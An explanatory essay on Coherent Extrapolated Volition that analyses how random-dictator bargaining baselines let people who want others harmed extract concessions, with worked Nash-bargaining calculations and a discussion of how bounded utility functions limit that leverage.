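# Threats and Deliberate Harm in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and What Bounded Utility Functions Change

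## Coherent extrapolated volition, utility and bargaining baselines

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, wherever those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He offered it as a way for the AI's programmers to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else.

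But people want incompatible things, and some want others to suffer. A working version of CEV needs a rule for combining wishes, and that rule determines how much influence a wish to harm others has. Comparing the rules requires two concepts borrowed from economics and philosophy, the utility function and the disagreement point.

### What CEV extrapolates, and from whom

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has followed Fred's instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his *volition*, and extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose with better information. Filling in missing facts is the easy case, but CEV also covers what people would want if they thought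 faster and for longer, grew closer to the people they wish to be, and influenced each other as they would if they "had grown up farther together".

In Yudkowsky's second story about Fred, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. This is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would repudiate it and be horrified at his earlier self.

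This is CEV's first defence against cruelty, and it may prevent a great deal, since much cruelty rests on factual error or on impulses that the cruel person disowns. But the argument depends on Fred already holding a moral belief that opposes his hatred. Extrapolation would not correct the hatred of a person who endorses it on reflection and would still endorse it with more knowledge. How many such people would remain is an open question. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolation would seek out the good in human nature, but said he was not sure.

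He restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. This version gives equal weight to the wishes of all currently living humans, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but excludes other mammals, the dead and any aliens. Extrapolation can still give animals a say later if most people would want that on reflection, whereas a mistaken inclusion at the start could be permanent. A commenter objected that one could argue just as well for weighting people by their present influence, or for counting everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also said that equal weights reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

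Including all living people means including those who want others harmed, on the same terms as everyone else. Even with equal weight, some people can have much more influence than others if the rule for combining preferences responds to how strongly people feel or to what they could do to each other.

### Coherence, and how the 2004 paper treats disagreement

On Arbital's account, "coherent" means that a CEV-following AI should act only where people's extrapolated volitions largely agree. For example, it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would object to, but it should not intervene in their choice of pizza toppings, about which they would still disagree.

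Most disputes fall between those two cases. In 2004 Yudkowsky described coherence as a matter of degree. It rises as more people share a wish, and as they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people object, but an objection counts for less if the objector's own wishes contradict each other (he calls this "muddle"). A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

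Yudkowsky writes that "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence," so steering humanity into one specific future takes more consensus than ruling one out. This asymmetry grows as the extrapolation moves further from wishes people today could recognise as their own. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant, much wiser selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

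Under these rules, a small group that wants other people hurt should get nothing. Torturing Steve, for example, is a specific, active outcome, so it needs broad agreement, and Steve's objection is about as strong and unmuddled as a human wish can be. Yudkowsky also argues that hatred should not accumulate across a population, because hatreds tend to be mutual, as between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. Mutual hatreds cancel, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

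The cancelling works less well when only one side hates the other, or when the victims have no vote. In Yudkowsky's example of the second case, 80% of people remain selfish and indifferent to others after extrapolation. They would not vote themselves into hell, but they might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would not harm these voters, and only the other 20% would object. He calls this a real possibility. Making it easy to block proposals can also help people who want others to suffer, because they can object to relieving that suffering. The 2004 paper gives no test for distinguishing protective objections from malicious ones, apart from the hope that malice will not survive extrapolation.

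Yudkowsky demoted these rules before he finished the paper. He had come to distinguish the *initial dynamic*, the process the AI runs first to find out what process people would prefer, from the world that might result. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the resulting world. He worried about inertia, because if every change requires a compromise, so does changing the rule that requires compromise, and people may never get rid of it. A sufficiently strong win might therefore need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The coherence rules "might make an appearance" in it, but he did not work out the conditions.

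The combining rule therefore stayed open, which left the protection that the coherence rules seemed to give uncertain. Yudkowsky declined to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he thought programmers who fixed the answer in advance would have taken over the world. He did allow a safeguard called the "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He also wrote that he would not help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them, and that a CEV should refuse too, but he presented this as one person's opinion and proposed no mechanism for it.

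Others have proposed rules to fill the gap. The post *CEV-inspired models* argues that discussion of CEV relies on guesswork because it lacks explicit models. It proposes a simple model that rescales each person's preferences so that the worst the AI could do to them scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adds up everyone's scores. Yudkowsky's Arbital article refers instead to a parliament of delegates who negotiate as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. Bostrom (2009) introduced the assumption of a random vote in *Moral uncertainty* to keep a majority bloc from holding absolute power. Both rules need a numerical measure of how much each person prefers one thing to another.

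### Utility functions and bounds

A utility function supplies that measure. It assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Take a person called Ana and three outcomes. The neutral one has utility 0, the best has +1 and the worst has −H. The number H, the harm ratio, measures how far the worst outcome lies below neutral compared with how far the best lies above it. One can find it by offering Ana gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Look for the gamble between best and worst that Ana considers exactly as good as neutral. If it gives the best outcome with probability q, then

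q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−H) = 0, which gives H = q / (1 − q).

If Ana is indifferent when the risk of the worst outcome is one in ten, H is 9. If she is indifferent only when the risk is one in 101, H is 100. A high harm ratio therefore means that a person would refuse even a small risk of the worst outcome.

The numbers are a convention, as on temperature scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with a scale for holiday destinations, multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1. If Ana's utilities with H = 9 are rescaled the same way, neutral becomes 1, best becomes 5 and worst becomes −35. The gamble with a one-in-ten risk now has expected utility 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−35) = 1, which again equals neutral. Ana's choices stay the same under any such rescaling with a positive multiplier. The harm ratio also stays the same, since worst is now 36 units below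 neutral and best is 4 above it, and 36 / 4 = 9.

This freedom causes a problem when several people are involved. Two people can rank the same holidays, and the same gambles over holidays, in exactly the same way, even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices over those options do not reveal the difference. Anyone who wants to add utilities across people must therefore first pick a rule for rescaling them, called a *normalisation*. *CEV-inspired models* sets everyone's worst to 0 and best to 1. Bargaining can avoid the problem, since each party only needs to compare an offer with what that same party gets if talks fail.

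A utility function is *bounded below* if no outcome falls beneath some fixed number, and *bounded above* if no outcome exceeds some fixed number. It is unbounded below if, for any number, some outcome falls beneath it. Rescaling the function changes the size of a bound, so the size is meaningful only relative to a fixed comparison, such as the gap between neutral and best. If Ana's utility never falls below −9, she would accept a risk of just under one in ten of any outcome whatsoever for the remaining chance of her best outcome. If her utility has no lower bound, then for every risk, however tiny, some outcome is bad enough to make her refuse. She also has no worst outcome, so H rises without limit as someone thinks of worse things to do to her.

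Philosophers have mostly argued about upper bounds on utility, because of a puzzle from 1713. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet paying a fortune to play seems absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces one answer to Gabriel Cramér, who wrote in 1728 that beyond 10 or 20 million coins, more money would bring him no more pleasure. If utility has a ceiling like that, the game's expected utility is finite. For this reason, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

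Another argument for bounded utility comes from the axioms of expected utility theory. The continuity axiom requires that whenever B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C were infinitely good, any chance of it would be better than B, so no such gamble would exist. The axiom therefore rules out outcomes of infinite value. To also rule out finite values that rise without limit, the axioms must cover gambles with infinitely many possible results, like the St. Petersburg game. Defenders of unbounded utility can reject the continuity axiom for such gambles, and they can ask why a further day in heaven should ever be worth less than the one before. Whether further torment ever stops making things worse matters more for CEV, because what a person will concede to avoid a harm depends on how low its utility can be.

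### The disagreement point

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party expects if negotiation fails. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 to divide, and each values money in direct proportion to its amount. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, the natural result by symmetry is $50 each. Now suppose Ana receives $40 from someone else if the talks fail, so she will refuse any share below $40. The standard solution, due to John Nash, picks the split that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point, here (a − 40) × (100 − a), where a is Ana's share. Changing only the disagreement point therefore moves the result to $70 for Ana and $30 for Ben.

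Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why the disagreement point matters so much. An agreement is considered only if it leaves no party worse off than disagreement would, and a party that would gain little from agreeing has a stronger bargaining position.

The designer of a CEV has to stipulate the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, because the delegates are parts of a calculation and can't walk away to find out what happens, as real negotiators can. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with bargainers that are moral theories between which a person is undecided, and they list several candidates. One gives every party the lowest utility available to it. Another is that nothing gets done. A third is the *random dictator point*, at which a lottery selects one party, with chances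 in proportion to the parties' weights, and the winner's favourite option is carried out in full.

For Ana and Ben, the random-dictator baseline is a coin toss for the whole $100. If utility is proportional to money, the toss is worth $50 to each, and only an equal split satisfies them both. If instead both dislike risk, and utility is the square root of the money, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5 for each, the same as a certain $25. Any split that gives each at least $25 is then acceptable to both.

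Drawing lots seems fair, and Arbital suggests flipping a coin when two people want different kinds of juice and only one kind is available. But the baseline is undefined when the dictator has several equally favoured options and somebody else cares which is chosen, a technical problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set aside. In a population of billions this would happen constantly, since most people have no view on most of what happens to strangers.

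A more serious problem is that the dictator decides everything, including what happens to the other participants. In the division of money, the worst Ben can do to Ana is leave her with none. If instead the outcome Ben most wants is the one Ana most fears, then with H = 9 her baseline becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × (−9) = −4. An offer worth −3 to her now counts as an improvement, although it is far worse than the 0 she could insist on if disagreement meant that nothing got done.

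### Threats and hostile preferences

Ben wants Ana harmed, and the baseline gives him a chance of getting that, but he has not threatened her. In a threat, a party commits to harming someone unless they concede, though it would otherwise have no wish to harm them. Einer Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, gives a test from the law of blackmail and duress, under which a threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have occurred had the threat been impossible to make. For example, a blackmailer who could not ask for money would usually have no reason to publish the photographs.

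Ordinary haggling also involves threats, since each side may walk away. The post *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes trade from extortion by how refusing affects the person who refuses. Turning down a trade leaves them where they started, while resisting an extorter who follows through leaves them worse off than if the extorter had never appeared. The extorter makes the threat only to force them to give in.

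This is why refusal can work against threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats too. Someone who expects a refusal has little to gain from making a threat. Refusal can still fail, because carrying out a threat can give the threatener a reputation for ruthlessness that makes later threats more credible.

Refusing to give in to threats does not deter people who sincerely want to harm others. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes people who hold that heretics deserve eternal torture, and stresses that this position is "non strategic, normative". They would want the torture even if no heretic could ever concede anything. Yudkowsky, in a 2023 note added to the Arbital article, calls such agents "spoilants". His term also covers agents without malice whose aims happen to bring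 about what others least want. A hostile participant, meaning someone who wants others harmed for its own sake, can still negotiate, for instance by giving up a small chance of a terrible harm in return for the certainty of a lesser one.

To Ana, the victim, that offer looks much like extortion. If Ben were bluffing, a known policy of never conceding might have kept him from making a demand, and Ana would have lost nothing by it. But he means it, so her refusal only sends them both back to the coin toss, which is worth −4 to her, while the offer was worth −3.

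## How a wish to harm becomes bargaining power in the parliamentary version

A disagreement point that leaves Ana worse off than if nothing happened seems an odd choice for a procedure meant to help everyone. The philosophers who came up with it were asking what one person should do when undecided between moral theories, and drawing lots has real advantages for that purpose.

### A parliament of moral theories

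Bostrom's 2009 post considers someone who gives a 10% chance to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, and a 90% chance to egoism. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom expected this person to live mostly selfishly but perhaps to give some income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates care so much about those risks that they would trade away their influence over other things for this.

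But the egoists hold 90 of the 100 seats, and if the majority simply wins, they have no reason to trade with anyone. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, and the delegates never find out.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea at length. In its main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat ban on eating pork. In a parliament of 100, 60 delegates therefore firmly oppose the pie, and the ten who represent the all-animals theory also firmly oppose the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few would put it first.

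If the delegates expect a lottery, every vote for pie or clams carries some risk that Kira will eat that dish, so the delegates who object have a reason to offer something in return for those votes. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on curry. They see it as a strength of the method that even a large majority has to make concessions until the lottery contains "no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn".

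Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's trick because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects. They admit that members of a real parliament would see through the trick, at least over time, but the delegates are imaginary, so the designer can stipulate that they don't know about it.

Newberry and Ord prefer not to call their system a random dictatorship, because delegates may vote for a compromise instead of their favourite option. But if bargaining fails, each delegate votes for their favourite, and a lottery over those votes is the random-dictator baseline.

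*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, gives an example in which the baseline works as intended. Giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and canaries in another, and a rescuer finds two theories about how much each animal matters equally likely. One theory scores saving the giraffes at 10 and saving the canaries at 20, while the other scores them at 10 and 5. A third option, which saves some of each, scores 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second. The baseline, a coin toss to decide which theory gets its way, is worth 15 to the first and 7.5 to the second, so both delegates prefer the third option.

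### From theories to people

The Arbital article on CEV adopts this parliament, with delegates representing people's extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky chose it because it lets a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. He gives the example of animal-rights activists, who should not need to seize control of a CEV to protect animals. Once a superintelligence could meet people's needs in other ways, most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Cederborg calls this version of the proposal Parliamentary CEV, or PCEV.

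Among people, the lottery also protects minorities from cruelty. The post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) describes a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting rules would give the majority this outcome, however little they cared about it. If they expect a lottery, they face a 49% chance that the people they plan to hurt will decide everything, and the post argues that they would back down immediately. Removing the lottery assumption would therefore bring back a different danger, that a majority could hurt a minority.

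PCEV must also specify how many votes the parliament holds. Newberry and Ord show that separate votes can produce a cycle. Suppose one third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Settling everything in one vote avoids this problem, but Newberry and Ord consider that too complex to be of practical use to a person. For PCEV, Cederborg assumes a single vote on which successor AI to build. The options then include every way a superintelligence might treat people, and some of those are far worse than any of Kira's options.

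### The fanatics and the heretics

Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents one person perfectly, so the result does not depend on a mistake in the extrapolation. In his scenario, a tiny number of people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as it can. He calls this outcome maximum punishment (MP).

Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for MP, since they believe that even a few votes give it some chance of happening. The heretics' delegates believe this too. They cannot remove the danger by outvoting the fanatics, because losing votes still count in a lottery, so they have to persuade them to vote for something else.

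The fanatics would give up a small chance of MP for a large chance of a lesser punishment (LP). The heretics would also rather face a large chance of LP than a small chance of MP, if MP is bad enough. In Cederborg's account, most of the heretics' delegates therefore agree to vote for LP along with the fanatics. LP gets the most votes, so the AI carries it out.

LP can be terrible. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It subjects them to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10^15 subjective years. The only limit on how bad LP can be is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. Suppose a heretic's utility is +1 for the best outcome, −100 for LP and −1,000,000 for MP. The drop from the best outcome to LP is then about 0.01% of the range, so the heretic's delegate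 will treat it as a minor concession.

The fanatics could never have brought about MP on their own, because they have only a tiny share of the votes and the real rule is that the most votes win. The heretics' delegates accept LP to escape a danger that exists only because the designers misinformed them about the voting rule. Telling them the truth would end the fanatics' leverage over them, but the 51% majority would then have no need to compromise.

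Newberry and Ord argued that the parliament resists fanaticism, in the sense of a theory that dominates decisions by claiming enormous stakes. A theory's power comes from its number of delegates, so it cannot gain more influence overall by treating everything as urgent. If the fanatics' hatred became ten times as intense, all their utilities would rise in proportion and the bargaining would come out the same. But the more the heretics dread the outcome the fanatics would vote for, the more bargaining power the fanatics have. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The worse the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for in return for dropping it.

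Yudkowsky's animal-rights example is vulnerable to the same problem. The activists get their way with few concessions because he assumes that hardly anyone gains much from hurting animals. If some people wanted animals to suffer, the activists would have to concede something to stop them, and the more the activists cared about animals, the more they would concede.

Cederborg says the fault arises because the heretics lack influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, and he proposes a modified rule that would give them some. He addresses his argument to people who would mind the result, and accepts that someone who hates all humans would have no reason to see a flaw.

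### Yudkowsky's note and the most that can be extracted

Yudkowsky conceded the point in the 2023 note on Arbital. He says the problem arises when most people's utility functions have "negative skew", meaning that the same resources can do them much more harm than good. In his example, a hostile agent can cause a loss of 100 with resources that a friendly one could use to produce a gain of at most 1. If 1% of the population are hostile in this way, he concludes, they "can steal the entire future" by demanding that all resources be used as they wish in exchange for not doing harm.

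He calls this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

A short calculation shows where his figures come from. Let p be the hostile share of the population. As with Ana, an ordinary person's utility is 1 for the best outcome, 0 for a neutral one and −H for the worst. Suppose also that ordinary people broadly agree on what is best, so that it makes no difference which of them the lottery picks. It picks one of them with probability 1 − p, and a hostile person with probability p. An ordinary person's disagreement value is therefore

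(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−H) = 1 − p(1 + H).

A delegate will accept any offer above this value. The best outcome is worth 1, so the hostile group can extract at most p(1 + H) of the gap between the neutral and best outcomes.

With p at 1%, the ceiling is 2% for a harm ratio of 1 and 11% for a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 99 it reaches 100%, and ordinary people would accept a future no better than neutral. At Yudkowsky's ratio of 100, they would accept one slightly worse than neutral, at −0.01. If H were 0, so that the worst a hostile dictator could do was leave people with nothing, the ceiling would be 1%, which matches the group's share of the population, so anything above 1% is a reward for wanting to do harm.

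Past this point the hostile group can extract more than resources. With p at 1% and H at 1,000, an ordinary person's disagreement value is −9.01, so their delegate would accept a guaranteed outcome nine times as far below neutral as the best outcome is above it. This result matches Cederborg's thought experiment, in which the heretics agree to be hurt.

The effect can occur without a superintelligence or a huge population. A reader reviewing *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. To put numbers on it, suppose that if any of the other four wins the draw, those four share the cake, and that each finds being spanked four times as bad as getting a share is good. The sadist has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each of the others has a disagreement value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.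 They would give up all the cake to avoid the draw.

The assumption that ordinary people agree on what is best keeps these figures low. Suppose instead that each ordinary person wants something different and would find a future chosen by any other ordinary person neutral. Among billions of people, each has a negligible chance of winning the lottery, so the disagreement value falls to about −pH. This is below neutral for any H above zero, so each ordinary person would accept a future worth nothing to them, even if the hostile group were tiny and the harm mild. Real populations lie between these two cases, because people disagree about a great deal but most would presumably find a stranger's idea of a good future better than neutral.

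### What the bargaining rule decides

The hostile group can get at most a share p(1 + H) of the resources, and only if it can make a final offer that leaves everyone else barely better off than the lottery would. At the opposite extreme, the others could offer it only slightly more than its own disagreement value. For p = 1% and H = 99, the hostile group could get anywhere from 1% to 100% of the resources, depending on how the delegates divide the gains from a deal.

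Newberry and Ord do not specify a bargaining rule, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, and neither do Cederborg or Yudkowsky. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the results. For a population, this is equivalent to multiplying everyone's gains, so it makes no difference whether like-minded people bargain separately or as a bloc. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not apply the rule to hostile people, so the calculation below extends their method and is not a result they state.

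Let x be the share of all resources that the hostile group gets in return for doing no harm. Suppose that everyone's utility is proportional to resources, so an ordinary person has utility 1 − x, and that hostile people value controlling everything without harming anyone as much as the harm they would otherwise do. Both are worth 1 to them, and a future run entirely by ordinary people is worth 0, so their disagreement value is p.

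An ordinary person's gain from the deal is (1 − x) − [1 − p(1 + H)], which simplifies to p(1 + H) − x. A hostile person's gain is x − p. The rule picks the x that maximises

(p(1 + H) − x)^(1 − p) × (x − p)^p.

Whatever x is, the two gains add up to pH. A product of this form is largest when each side's gain is in proportion to its exponent, so the hostile side gains p × pH. Adding this to its disagreement value gives

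x = p + p²H = p(1 + pH).

The results for a hostile share of 1% are very different from the ceiling:

| Harm ratio H | Most the hostile group could extract, p(1 + H) | Share under the Nash rule, p(1 + pH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 99 | 100% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | more than everything | 11% |
| 9,900 | more than everything | 100% |

With figures close to Yudkowsky's, the hostile group roughly doubles its share, from 1% to 2%. This reward is unjust, but it is much less than the entire future. To take everything under the Nash rule, the group needs a harm ratio of (1 − p)/p², or roughly 1/p², compared with roughly 1/p for the ceiling. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition under which a theory with very little credence determines the whole outcome, and putting these numbers into it gives the same threshold. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion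 therefore holds only if the hostile group has nearly all the bargaining power, and his note gives no reason to think it would.

Group size also matters more under the Nash rule. Each hostile person receives 1 + pH times an equal share, so each person's bonus grows with the size of the group. With H at 99, doubling the hostile share from 1% to 2% triples what the group receives, from about 2% of everything to about 6%. If only one person in a million is hostile, the bonus at H = 99 is about a hundredth of 1% of an equal share. Such a group could take everything only if the worst outcome were about a trillion times as bad as the best is good. But if utility has no lower bound, H can exceed a trillion.

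These results assume that the hostile group will accept resources in place of harm. Cederborg's fanatics want punishment, and the same method shows how much his conclusion depends on H. Suppose p is again 1%, and LP is worth −9 to the heretics and half as much as MP to the fanatics. Without a deal, the fanatics expect a 1% chance of MP, so they do better if LP gets more than 2% of the votes. They supply 1% themselves and need only slightly more than another 1% of the population to join them. Almost all the heretics could still vote for the best outcome, and it would win the actual count.

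Cederborg's step from "the fanatics need a deal" to "most heretics vote for LP" therefore requires that the fanatics can hold out for much more than their minimum. At H = 1,000, the heretics would accept a certainty of LP if they had to, since −9 is slightly better than their disagreement value of −9.01. But if the only options are LP, MP and the best outcome, the Nash rule gives LP just 3% of the votes at that ratio. LP gets half the votes when H is about 48,000, and all of them at about 98,000. Other values for LP would move these thresholds, but for any LP that the fanatics prefer to their 1% chance of MP, there is some H beyond which the Nash rule gives LP all the votes. Cederborg's conclusion holds if a superintelligence can make MP bad enough, and he thinks it very safe to assume that it could.

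The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the vote, but the AI actually counts the votes, which also complicates the result for resources. A delegate whose utility is proportional to resources is equally content with two deals. In one, everybody votes to give the hostile group 2% of the resources. In the other, 2% of the votes go to giving it everything and 98% to giving it nothing. When the AI counts the votes, the group gets 2% under the first deal and nothing under the second. The Nash rule depends only on expected utilities, so it does not favour either deal. If the delegates disliked risk even slightly, they would choose the first, so the hostile group would probably keep its gains.

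### Why moral theories seldom cause this problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition covers moral theories as well as people, so in principle a theory with 1% credence could control a person's decisions. They say it is unclear whether any realistic case meets the condition. One reason to expect few such cases is that moral theories rarely favor an outcome because another theory ranks it as bad. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* notes that a theory could require outcomes that are as bad as possible by another theory's standards, and that such a theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament. But it would be very surprising to find a person who took that theory seriously while trying to work out what is right.

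Theories can still oppose each other directly. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor called Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or mosquito nets against malaria. The utilitarian delegate scores the fertility programme at +10 and the contraception programme at −10, and the anti-natalist delegate's scores are the reverse. Splitting the money evenly between those two programmes would leave both delegates at 0. Both score mosquito nets at +3, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

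The conflict is as direct as the one between Ana and Ben, but it does little damage. The harm ratio is only 1, because each theory's worst option is as bad as its best is good. The anti-natalist delegate also has no interest in frustrating utilitarians for its own sake. Preventing births happens to frustrate them, and both sides can gain from mosquito nets. Such a compromise is harder to find when one side values the other's suffering in itself, because whatever relieves the victims is a loss to those who want them hurt.

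A donor's options are also limited to what one person can do with some money, while the delegates in PCEV choose among everything a superintelligence could do. This wider choice makes a high harm ratio much more likely. Someone who is unsure about ethics includes only the theories they find plausible in their parliament, whereas PCEV includes everyone alive. According to the 2025 post, a group that large is guaranteed to include some people who want to hurt others.

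## What bounds on utility change, and what they leave in place

In Cederborg's scenario, the heretics' delegates accept the lesser punishment (LP) because they consider the maximum punishment (MP) far worse. If a person's utility has a floor and LP is close to it, MP cannot be far worse, and the argument fails. A commenter raised this objection under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The commenter was apparently Roko, who wrote a post on "Goalcraft" (the question of which goals to give an AI), since Cederborg's reply mentions the commenter's post on that subject.

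The commenter called Cederborg's result a type of Pascal's mugging, and thought that unbounded utility functions represent human preferences poorly. With a bounded function, LP and MP would have very similar utilities, and nobody could be mugged in this way. But the commenter thought that PCEV was probably badly designed even with bounded utility, because nobody should gain by trying to harm others.

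### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if your utility falls in proportion to the number of deaths, he can name a number so large that paying him has the higher expected utility.

Yudkowsky worried about methods that assign higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In the notation he uses, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The extra arrow hardly lengthens the description, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the story into a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are finite, and Pascal still hands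 over his wallet.

A bound on utility prevents Pascal's mugging, because when a threat is improbable enough, avoiding it isn't worth paying five dollars. The heretics' delegates seem to be in a similar position, since they concede a great deal to avoid an unlikely outcome. Cederborg replied that "Pascal's mugging" usually refers to much smaller probabilities. He would not use the term if one person in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, were a fanatic, and he regretted having written that there were a "tiny number" of fanatics.

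*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines fanaticism as a systematic vulnerability to domination by theories with low credence, and it allows the threshold for "low" to be anywhere between zero and one half. By that definition, a decision rule can be fanatical without involving tiny probabilities, for example by giving a small group too much power at 1% or at 20%.

The two cases also differ in a way that favours Cederborg. Someone facing the mugger can treat the size of the threat as a reason to disbelieve it, but a delegate in PCEV can't, because every vote has the same chance of being drawn, however terrible its outcome would be.

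Cederborg granted that the bargain would not end in LP if LP were close to the worst outcome on the heretics' utility scale. But he thought such a scale would misrepresent them, because LP is limited to treatment the heretic can comprehend, while in MP a superintelligence would use all its ingenuity to horrify that heretic in particular. He compared this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies a human could understand, and he would bet on the other even if it started with far fewer tanks.

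If someone's utility has a floor just below LP, nothing the AI invents can be much worse for them than LP. But a bounded utility function can also have a much lower floor. If the minimum is −1,000,000 and LP is worth −100, MP is still 10,000 times as bad as LP. The answer therefore depends on how low the floor is compared with how many people are hostile, and not only on the AI's ingenuity.

### How low the floor must be

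An ordinary person's disagreement value is 1 − p(1 + H), where p is the hostile share and H the harm ratio. The distance from their worst outcome to their best is 1 + H, so their delegate will give up at most a fraction p of that distance. If 1% of people are hostile, the delegate accepts only outcomes in the top 1% of the range.

Now suppose the hostile group offers a certain outcome worth −L. This is 1 + L below the best outcome, so the delegate accepts only if 1 + L is no more than p(1 + H), which means

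H ≥ (1 + L)/p − 1.

The table gives the smallest harm ratio at which ordinary people would accept each outcome:

| Outcome offered | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (L = 0) | 9 | 99 | 9,999 | 999,999 |
| L = 1 | 19 | 199 | 19,999 | 1,999,999 |
| L = 9 | 99 | 999 | 99,999 | 9,999,999 |
| L = 90 | 909 | 9,099 | 909,999 | 90,999,999 |

These figures assume that the hostile group has all the bargaining power. Under the Nash rule, it would need much higher ratios.

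The commenter was right that the bargain cannot end in LP if LP and MP are similar. If LP were even half as bad as MP, the bargain could end there only if the hostile group made up about half the population. If the hostile group were 1% of the population and the floor were −1,000, ordinary people would never accept an outcome worth −90.

If utility has no floor, any hostile share of the population above zero could bring everyone else down to neutral, provided the AI can make the harm bad enough. In a population of 8 billion, one hostile person could do this if the worst outcome were about 8 billion times as bad as the best is good. Under the Nash rule the ratio would have to be about 6 × 10^19, but utility with no floor can fall that far too. An AI has finite resources, so in practice there is a limit to how bad an outcome it could cause. It is unclear whether that limit would protect anyone,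 because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do to a mind.

With a floor, the danger therefore depends on the hostile group's share of the population. To bring ordinary people down to neutral, that share must be at least 1/(1 + H), which is about 9% when H is 10 and about 0.1% when H is 1,000.

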